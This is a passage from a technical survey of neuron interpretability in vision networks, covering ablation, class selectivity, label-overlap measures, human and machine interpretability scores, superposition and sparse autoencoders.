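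Removing two units together can change a prediction that removing either one alone would not, even if the units don't duplicate each other. If the correct class is ahead by 3 points and two unrelated units contribute 2 points each to that lead, removing one leaves the class ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 1. Pairwise ablation therefore shows that single-unit tests can underestimate importance, but establishing redundancy also requires comparing what the units respond to.

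Testing every combination of units isn't feasible, because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three. Morcos and colleagues instead removed more and more units in random order and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A large area means the network tolerates losing many units. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various training settings, this area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. The area is a useful score for a whole network, but it doesn't identify which units matter.

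Retraining can make units look even more dispensable. Meyes and colleagues removed filters in rounds from one of the two most important layers of VGG19, retraining the network after each round. After they had removed about 80% of that layer's filters, the network's top-five accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the original.

### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place, because it damages a network that has learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided this by adding a term to the training objective:

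new loss = usual loss - α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers all convolutional layers but not the output layer, which must be selective to classify images. Twenty networks were trained with each setting. Tiny ImageNet, in the table below, is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
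|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 2.5 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

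Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the weakest setting, and to about 25% at a strong one. Some of this loss may have occurred because any extra objective can interfere with training. Interference probably doesn't explain all of it, though, because penalizing selectivity at similar strengths did much less harm or even helped.

The penalty could shift selectivity from single units into combinations of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that these had also become less selective.

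This is better evidence than ablation that networks can classify images well without highly class-selective units. It is consistent with the finding that particular units matter to particular classes in an ordinary network, since a network may come to depend on units it could have done without. It also concerns classes rather than features. A unit with low class selectivity can still be easy to describe if, for example, it detects fur or vertical edges, which appear in many classes.

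### Testing the overlap measures

IoU is only one way to compare a unit with a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures. It begins with the example of a unit that responds to pets. Given six images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active only for the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed label | Recall: share of active images that show the concept | Precision: share of the concept's images that activate the unit | IoU |
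|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, recall doesn't distinguish the correct label, "pet", from "animal", which is too broad, and precision doesn't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU singles out the correct label. (Some papers swap the names "recall" and "precision".) Showing people a unit's most activating images and asking whether a label fits measures only recall.

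Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Both start with a unit's best label and a list of the images that label applies to. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, and the extra-labels test adds about as many random images as the list already contains. A good measure's score should fall in both tests. They tested units from vision and language models and required the score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of them.

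They also tested how well each measure identified the correct label for units whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. In the last column below, 1 means every correct label scored higher than every incorrect one.

| Measure | Units where the score fell: missing labels | Units where the score fell: extra labels | Separating right labels from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
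| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |

Only the first four measures in the table and the F1 score passed both tests. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

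Most of the failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one of every 10,000 images and a unit detects it perfectly. Removing half of the concept's labels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5 but lowers the accuracy only from 1 to 0.99995, because the unit and the labels still agree on nearly every image.

The difference in mean activation fails the missing-labels test for a similar reason. For a rare concept, moving half of its images into the much larger comparison group hardly changes that group's average. The class selectivity index has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of averages, which is why the unit that responded to ten of 1,000 classes could score 0.98.

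Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. IoU passed both but was only slightly better than precision at separating correct labels from incorrect ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that measures like IoU lose information by reducing each activation to "active" or "inactive", and that no single threshold suits every unit. They tuned the threshold for each measure, whereas Network Dissection fixes it in advance, so their results support the IoU formula but not the 0.5% threshold or the 0.04 cut-off.

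Cosine similarity has a different problem, which is that adding a constant to every activation changes the score, although the unit distinguishes the images just as well. If a unit's activations for four images are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and only the first image shows the concept, the cosine is 1. Adding 1 to every activation lowers the cosine to 0.76, while the correlation stays at 1. Correlation is therefore the safest measure in the table, at least for describing which inputs activate a unit, but none of the measures shows how the unit affects the network's output.

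### How much a label depends on the images

Even a good measure can pick the wrong label if the set of images is too small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score could be from its true value. For IoU, the margin of error is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. If n is 700 and δ is 0.05, the margin is 0.05. Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts means dividing δ by 1,197, as in the Bonferroni correction. The margin then rises to 0.09, more than twice Network Dissection's cut-off. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 54,000 such images.

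Network Dissection counts pixels, but using the number of pixels as n would be pseudoreplication and would greatly understate the error.

In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy approached its true value faster than the other four measures, including IoU, but this is a poor reason to use accuracy, because it failed both label tests. For a concept present in one of 1,000 images, IoU approached its true value much faster than AUC did.

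They also measured how stable the labels are. They drew 100 new sets of the same size from the original images, allowing repeats, and relabelled each unit with each set. For each unit, they then added labels in order of frequency until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. A unit labelled "dog" 70 times, "cat" 26 times and "fur" 4 times would keep "dog" and "cat". On a ResNet50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which replaces outlined regions with a model trained on images and text. Yan and colleagues suggest that the outlines may explain the difference.

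Stable labels can still be wrong. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, a unit that responds to cows could be labelled "grass" in all 100 runs. Yan and colleagues derive a minimum probability that the correct label is among those kept, but it holds only if that label is a candidate and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a known margin. They also treat the 100 runs as independent, although the runs all reuse the same images and could all be wrong for the same reason. Repeating the labelling on a separately collected dataset would be a better check.

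## Whether scores predict what people understand about a unit

Even a stable, accurate label may not help people predict how a unit will respond to a new image. Researchers can test these predictions without using labels.

### The two-image test

A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine that activate it weakly, and two new images, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant then tries to pick the new image that activates the unit more. If the strong images all show spirals, for example, most people would pick a snail shell over a brick wall. The unit's human score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. For a convolutional unit, an image's activation is the average over the feature map.

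Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 units from nine image networks. About 30 people judged each unit. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks, and published them as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset.

One study tested whether units are easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and they did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

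The 80% applies only to the most extreme images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations. People's accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. Units that were easy in the original test did not necessarily stay easy.

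Synthetic reference images, which a program adjusts step by step to raise the unit's activation, helped people less than photographs did. At the 99th percentile, people who saw the synthetic images did little better than guessing.

People can pass the test without knowing exactly what a unit detects. The photographs that most activate a feather detector would mostly show birds, so someone who thought it detected beaks would usually pick correctly.

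A score of 50% also isn't always the right baseline. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a transformer, because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Those scores are about 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, which puts the transformer ahead, so differences of a few points between networks mean little.

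### Contrast and sparseness of feature maps

Human scores varied considerably between units of the same network. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether three measures of the units' feature maps, averaged over the ImageNet validation images, could explain this variation.

| Measure | Why it might predict human scores | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Local contrast within the maps | People may find a feature more easily if the activation is concentrated in one place | Between -0.24 and 0.14, depending on the network |
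| Share of activations that are zero or negative | A unit that is rarely active may respond to one specific feature | Weak and not significant |
| Share of images for which the whole map is zero or negative | The same | No strong relationship |

After ReLU, the second measure is APoZ and the third is how often a unit produces a dead map. Neither reliably predicts whether people can understand the unit.

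The correlations for contrast were negative in some networks and positive in others. Even the strongest, -0.24, would account for only about 6% of the variation in the units' ranks. The test could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. With 84 units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold. The human scores are also noisy. With 30 responses, the standard error for a unit that people get right 80% of the time is about 7 percentage points.

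A unit's sparseness could fail to predict how well people understand it. Suppose two units each respond to three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one to three breeds of spaniel and the other to pineapples, church organs and zebras. They could have the same APoZ, but people would find the second unit much harder to predict.

No published study appears to have compared histogram entropy, feature purity or feature entropy with these human scores. The APoZ result gives some reason to doubt that histogram entropy would predict them well, because a large share of zeros lowers the entropy. If 95% of a map's activations are zero, its entropy with 32 bins is at most 0.53 bits out of a possible 5.

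It is harder to guess how well feature entropy would predict what people understand, because a unit that detects a texture anywhere in the image could be easy to understand and still have widely varying birth times. Researchers could test both entropies on the convolutional units in IMI, but they would first have to average feature entropy over many classes. Feature purity describes a whole layer, so they could compare it only with the average human score of the layer's units. Those averages would be imprecise because IMI has only a few units from most layers.

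Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers and found that people understood features better in networks whose features were active in small, concentrated regions. This seems to conflict with the result for contrast. But six networks are a small sample, and the study compared whole networks rather than individual units. The features were also combinations of units.

The tasks also differed. In one, people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Concentrated activity might make that easier without helping people choose between two images. This can't be the whole explanation, because concentrated activity was also associated with better results when people described the features in words.

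### The Machine Interpretability Score

Testing people is slow and expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with a program. Its Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) relies on DreamSim, a model adjusted to match human judgements of how similar two images look. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the lists.

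The MIS of a unit comes from the following steps:

1. Choose nine strongly activating reference images (E⁺), nine weakly activating ones (E⁻), and two new images, q⁺ (strong) and q⁻ (weak).
2. For each new image q, calculate its average similarity to the strong references, s(q, E⁺), and to the weak references, s(q, E⁻).
3. Subtract the second from the first to get Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) - s(q, E⁻).
4. Estimate the probability of a correct choice as p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(Δ(q⁺) - Δ(q⁻)) / 0.16)).
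5. Repeat with 20 different sets of images and average the results.

Here is one such calculation:

| New image | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Weak | 0.32 | 0.42 | -0.10 |

The difference between the two values of Δ is 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.19, so p is 1 / (1 + exp(-2.19)), or 0.90.

The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, but the program can't have done this. Cosines lie between -1 and 1, so the difference in step 4 is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 could never give a p above 0.65, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The constant is the only number in the formula that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human scores, and they used 5% of the units in IMI to do it.

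Rescaling a unit doesn't change its MIS, because the images keep the same order and the program therefore selects the same ones.

Across the individual units in IMI, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Noise in the human scores limits even a perfect measure to about 0.82, so there is little room for improvement on this dataset. Replacing DreamSim with an older similarity measure lowered the correlation to 0.70 (DISTS) or about 0.50 (LPIPS). Yet all three versions reached 0.98 or 0.99 when Zimmermann and colleagues compared averages for whole networks, so agreement on network averages is a much less demanding test than agreement on units.

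They then used the MIS to predict results for untested units. For both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 for GoogLeNet and 0.59 for ResNet-50. A new group of 236 people took the two-image test. They did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest, with randomly chosen units in between. The participants' accuracy was also close to the predicted values.

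This is stronger evidence than the correlation on IMI, because the MIS was computed first. The correlation on the new units was 0.85, but it isn't comparable with the 0.80 on IMI, because choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get.

### A survey of 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that testing that many units with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

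More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between -0.5 and -0.6. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the differences between networks came from the worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5.

The networks differed in design and training data as well as in accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that higher accuracy makes units harder to understand. Following a single network during training avoids some of these differences. In a ResNet-50, the average MIS was above 0.5 even before training, when the units seemed to respond largely to colour. It rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined over the remaining 99 while accuracy kept rising.

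Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Whether or not they are right, a high MIS does not show that a network has learned a lot. This ResNet-50 had its highest MIS after the first epoch, so the score would be a poor guide to when to stop training.

The MIS doesn't help find dead units either. The survey excluded every unit whose output was effectively constant, and these made up more than 1% of all units in 89 of the networks and more than 5% in 22.

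### Limits of the score

A unit's MIS, like its human score, can change if synthetic images replace the photographs used to explain the unit. The 2023 study found only a moderate correlation between human scores for the two kinds of image in a few networks, and no general trend.

The score also discards the spatial pattern, because it ranks images by the average over the feature map. A 14 × 14 map with a single activation of 98 and zeros elsewhere averages 0.5, and so does a map with 0.5 at every position. For a unit that detects buttons, a photograph of a button shop could rank far above one of a shirt, even if the unit responds to every button in both.

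The program also uses only extreme images, taking all its reference and new images from the 200 at each end of a unit's ranking of about 1.28 million. The MIS therefore estimates how well people would do on a test that becomes much harder when the images are only slightly less extreme. For the survey, Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated it with less extreme images, using the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

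The formula copies the two-image test, so it also allows the process of elimination that Colin and colleagues found. Suppose both new images in the example had a similarity of 0.35 to the strong references, so those references didn't help tell the images apart. The similarities to the weak references would still differ by 0.12, and p would be 0.68 instead of 0.50.

Researchers have begun to use the MIS well beyond the setting in which it was tested. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies it to language models and to neurons recorded in the visual cortex, as well as to image networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet-50. For the language models, the paper measures text similarity with GPT-2, because DreamSim works only on images. For the neurons, it takes 100 reference items from only 3,200 images, so they must be far less extreme than the original references. The correlation of 0.80 can't be assumed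 to hold in either case without new tests on people.

### Clarity and polysemanticity

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) take a different approach that doesn't require weakly activating images. They collect the images that most activate a unit and crop each one to the relevant part. A large pretrained model, DINOv2 by default, then turns each cropped image into a vector.

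A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, over all pairs. To measure polysemanticity, meaning that a unit responds to several unrelated things, they use a standard clustering method to split the vectors into two groups. They add up the vectors in each group and calculate

polysemanticity = 1 - cos(sum of group 1, sum of group 2).

Clarity alone can't distinguish two separate themes from one vague theme. In this example, each unit has four patches, two in each group, and every vector has a length of 1:

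| What the patches show | Similarity within groups | Similarity between groups | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lighthouses and two violins | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Four loosely related seaside scenes | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Dreyer and colleagues compared these measures with human judgements in separate online studies. For clarity, people rated how easy it was to understand the common theme of a set of patches, and chose the clearer of two sets. For polysemanticity, they said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. A third study covered the similarity between two units. The computed measures correlated with people's answers at above 0.74, and the polysemanticity measure generally matched answers about how many themes a unit had better than the clarity measure did.

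These correlations come from fairly attentive participants. Dreyer and colleagues kept 218 of the 306 sets of results, excluding the rest mostly because of answers to control questions, which is reasonable for paid online work. But in the similarity study, they also excluded people whose confidence in telling units apart didn't fall as expected when the units seemed more similar. This filter could have inflated the results, because the study then measured how well computed similarity matched people's ratings of both confidence and similarity.

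The units all came from late layers of ResNets, so the studies don't show whether the measures work for early layers. The task also differed from the two-image test, because people judged a set of patches instead of predicting a response. A unit's top patches could look clear because they all show Dalmatians, even if the unit ignored most other photographs of Dalmatians. Oikarinen and colleagues identified this weakness in recall.

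Clarity and the MIS can lead to different conclusions about training. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more extensively trained and more accurate version of ResNet50 had clearer units than the standard version, whereas across 835 networks the MIS tended to fall as accuracy rose. One pair of networks can easily be an exception to such a trend, and Dreyer and colleagues measured clarity in only one layer of each. When they trained smaller models on 26 classes, the results were closer to those for the MIS. Between epochs 39 and 399, clarity fell from 45.7% to 43.3% in a ResNet34 and from 36.4% to 33.8% in a VGG-13 with batch normalisation. In a VGG-13 without batch normalisation, it rose slightly, from 42.2% to 42.7%.

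They also penalized activations during training to make them sparser. At the strongest setting, clarity rose in all four networks they tested. In a ResNet34, for example, clarity rose from 45.0% to 60.2% and polysemanticity fell from 91.5% to 67.0%. This is compatible with the finding that sparseness doesn't predict human scores, because training with a penalty can change what all the units learn, even if the sparser units within an ordinary network are no easier to understand than the others.

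The penalty also measures sparseness only indirectly. It is the average size of the non-zero activations, so a network could reduce it by scaling its activations down without producing more zeros. The user studies didn't include these networks, so it is untested whether people would find their units easier to understand.

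## Scoring when one feature is spread over several units

A unit may respond to several unrelated things because the network has more features to represent than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how a network can manage this by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, instead of a unit of its own. This is superposition. Here, two units represent three features:

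| Image contains | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can separate all three. One unit computes max(0, A - B) and is active only for cats, another computes max(0, B - A) and is active only for cars, and a third computes max(0, A + B - 1) and is active only for boats. The scheme fails if an image contains both a cat and a car, because the activations are then the same as for a boat. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

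Unit A responds to two features, but a consistency score wouldn't show this. Feature entropy is calculated for one class at a time, so if A's maps have a birth time of 4 for every cat image and 6 for every boat image, its entropy is 0 for both classes, which is the best possible score.

The class selectivity index does fall, but how much depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, A averages 1 for cats and 1/9 for the rest, so its selectivity is 0.8, compared with 1 for a unit that responds only to cats. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, A's selectivity is 0.998. A measure of polysemanticity might detect A's two themes, but no score for a single unit can show that A and B together encode boats.

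### Evidence for single units

If any combination of units were as meaningful as a single unit, there would be little point in scoring single units. Earlier researchers had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places.

They replaced the units with 256 random combinations by rotating the axes of the layer's 256-dimensional space. With two units, a rotation of 45° would replace A and B with (A + B)/√2 and (A - B)/√2. A rotation loses no information, so the next layer can undo it and the network's accuracy stays the same. Yet the random rotation reduced Network Dissection's count of distinct concepts by 80%, as mentioned earlier. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. Zhou and colleagues also reported a significant fall in both networks they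 tested.

This is good evidence that units are special. A likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training favors features that line up with units.

Beating random rotations doesn't show that units are the best directions, because a random combination of 256 units mixes a little of each and is a weak baseline. In the two-unit example, the 45° rotation would help. (A + B)/√2 is 1.41 for boats and 0.71 for cats and cars, so with a suitable threshold it detects boats, which neither unit does alone. (A - B)/√2 is positive only for cats. In 256 dimensions, a random rotation is very unlikely to produce such useful combinations, so researchers have to search for them.

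### Evidence for combinations

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives the example of units that respond to both cats and the fronts of cars. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) presents the rotation result alongside evidence that networks encode one concept with several units and use one unit for several concepts.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for better directions in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each feature map to get 256 numbers per image, then clustered the images by these numbers. The centre of each cluster defined a direction. They then scored every direction and every unit by the computed similarity of its five most activating images.

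The clusters scored higher than the units. They also did better on an automated version of the two-image test, including with less extreme images. When Klindt and colleagues added pairs of units, most sums were less clear than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction were clearer.

The similarity program was only a rough substitute for people, matching human choices with an AUC of at most 0.71, and only in early layers, so the main analysis stopped there. Clusters were also clearer than units in an untrained network, so the gap doesn't show that training puts features into superposition. Training did change what the directions responded to. Colour predicted responses best before training, and class labels became much more useful predictors afterwards.

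*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) noted that researchers increasingly preferred combinations of units to single units, even though there was little empirical evidence from people to support this.

### Sparse autoencoders in convolutional networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns useful directions from a layer's activations. At each position in the feature maps, it approximates the list of activations, x, as

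x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₘdₘ,

where the d's are learned directions, the f's are their strengths (never negative) and b is a constant. There are usually more directions than units. In the basic version, training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ... + fₘ),

and the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero.

In the two-unit example, the activations for a boat are 1 and 1. The autoencoder could build them from the cat and car directions, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single boat direction, (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of 1.41. Training favours the lower total, and therefore a separate feature for boats. Repeating the calculation at every position gives each feature its own map, which researchers can score just as they score a unit's map.

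*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found units that detect curves at various angles, with gaps between the angles. Gorton found further curve detectors that filled several of the gaps, and confirmed this with artificial curves of known angle and radius.

Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased λ, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the double-curve feature was a flaw in the autoencoder. The examples are persuasive, but Gorton didn't systematically measure how often such splits succeed.

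The results also depend on which units the autoencoder receives. InceptionV1 has parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches. Training on all the branches of one layer together showed that many features are spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated in the five-by-five branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the work to later layers and reported specialised five-by-five branches there too.

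In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) grew neurons from the stem cells of healthy people and of patients with inherited Parkinson's disease. They trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 images to distinguish healthy neurons from those with one of three disease mutations, then trained autoencoders on a late layer with 512 units.

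| Representation | Features active at once | Variation not reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 512 units | Not given | None | 90.3% |
| 4,096 features, λ = 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 features, λ = 800 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5–89.9% |
| 4,096 features, λ = 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

Some of the original maps were active for two different cell structures, mitochondria and lysosomes, while the autoencoder produced maps for single structures, such as the envelope around the nucleus. Park and colleagues used the strongest penalty, λ = 3,200, for these examples, so the features that looked clearest omitted 72% of the variation in the layer. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the omitted part mattered little for telling the four classes apart, but it could still contain other features.

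They also used the features to predict how many cells in an image were dying, which the network had not been trained to do. For one mutation, an autoencoder with 8,192 features raised the share of variation explained from 0.288 to 0.345. Separating mixed features may have helped, but so may having 16 times as many inputs. A random expansion to 8,192 features would be a useful control.

### Whether the new features are safer to score

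Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection. The networks were vision transformers, so the results are closer to convolutional networks than those from language models, but not a direct test. They adapted a score from language models:

1. Divide each image into 16 squares and have a model describe each square in words.
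2. Give a language model the descriptions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images, and ask what the feature detects.
3. Using that explanation, have the model predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The explanation score did not agree with a monosemanticity score based on image similarity. The combination with the best explanation score, 0.43, had a monosemanticity score of only 0.001, while the combination with the best monosemanticity score, 0.106, had an explanation score of 0.16. It is unclear which score to trust. The explanation score correlated with human results at 0.62 in a study with 16 people, but the study covered two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

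Mixing strongly activating and random images also lets a model get a positive correlation without locating the feature. Suppose a feature is active in 4 of the 16 squares of each strongly activating image and in no squares of the random images. A model that predicted equal activation in every square of the strongly activating images, and none in the random images, would get a correlation of 0.38.

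Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured this effect in language-model data with the same mix of strong and random examples. The average activation of each passage alone gave a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's word-by-word predictions.

Chen also found a more obvious shortcut in a common test, where a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. Passages where the right answer was "no" had 3.6 marks on average, and the others had 1.9. A rule that ignored the explanation and counted marks, given the number used in the "no" passages, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

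The language models did not necessarily rely on this clue. When Chen removed it and retested one of them, its accuracy hardly changed. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features were wrong. The mark-counting shortcut is specific to text, but image tests can have other shortcuts, such as the process of elimination that helped people in the two-image test. Repeating a test with shuffled explanations, or with uninformative reference images, shows how much of a score comes from something other than the information they are meant to provide.

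Training can also make surprisingly little difference to scores. The apparently meaningful automatic scores that the first section described for language models with random weights were for sparse autoencoder features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that the gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest sizes, and that a different measure did separate them. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas features in the random models mostly responded to one word or a few.

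Language may be especially prone to this problem, because even a random network can keep individual words apart. But Klindt and colleagues' untrained image network also had clear directions, mostly for colour. A convolutional feature therefore needs the untrained-network baseline as much as a unit does, and it helps to check what the feature detects as well as how clear it looks.

An autoencoder can also reproduce activations well while missing most of the features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features. The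 result doesn't depend on language data, so it is a direct reason not to judge an image autoencoder by how well it reproduces activations.

In a second experiment, on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues restricted parts of the autoencoders to random values. These versions had an explanation score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal training. One version was only partly random, because training could change each direction as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

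Averages over features can hide problems as well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 autoencoders trained on language models. They gave a language model only an explanation of a feature and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly the feature would respond. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give 17%. The difference is small and didn't appear in every type of autoencoder, but it affects the features that people are most likely to examine.

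The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.7, and a dominant feature typically belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average feature. In one pair, the first feature responded to "the" and was active 316 times, while the second responded to possessives such as "whose" and was active 57 times. They were active together only 7 times, so the cosine between their activations would be 0.05 if they always activated with equal strength. Yet their directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction had a similar effect on the model's output.

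No comparable survey of convolutional networks seems to exist, so it is unknown how common such pairs are there. Comparing feature maps alone would miss them, because the two features are rarely active in the same place. Finding them would also require comparing the features' directions or, for ordinary units, the weights that the next layer applies to each unit.
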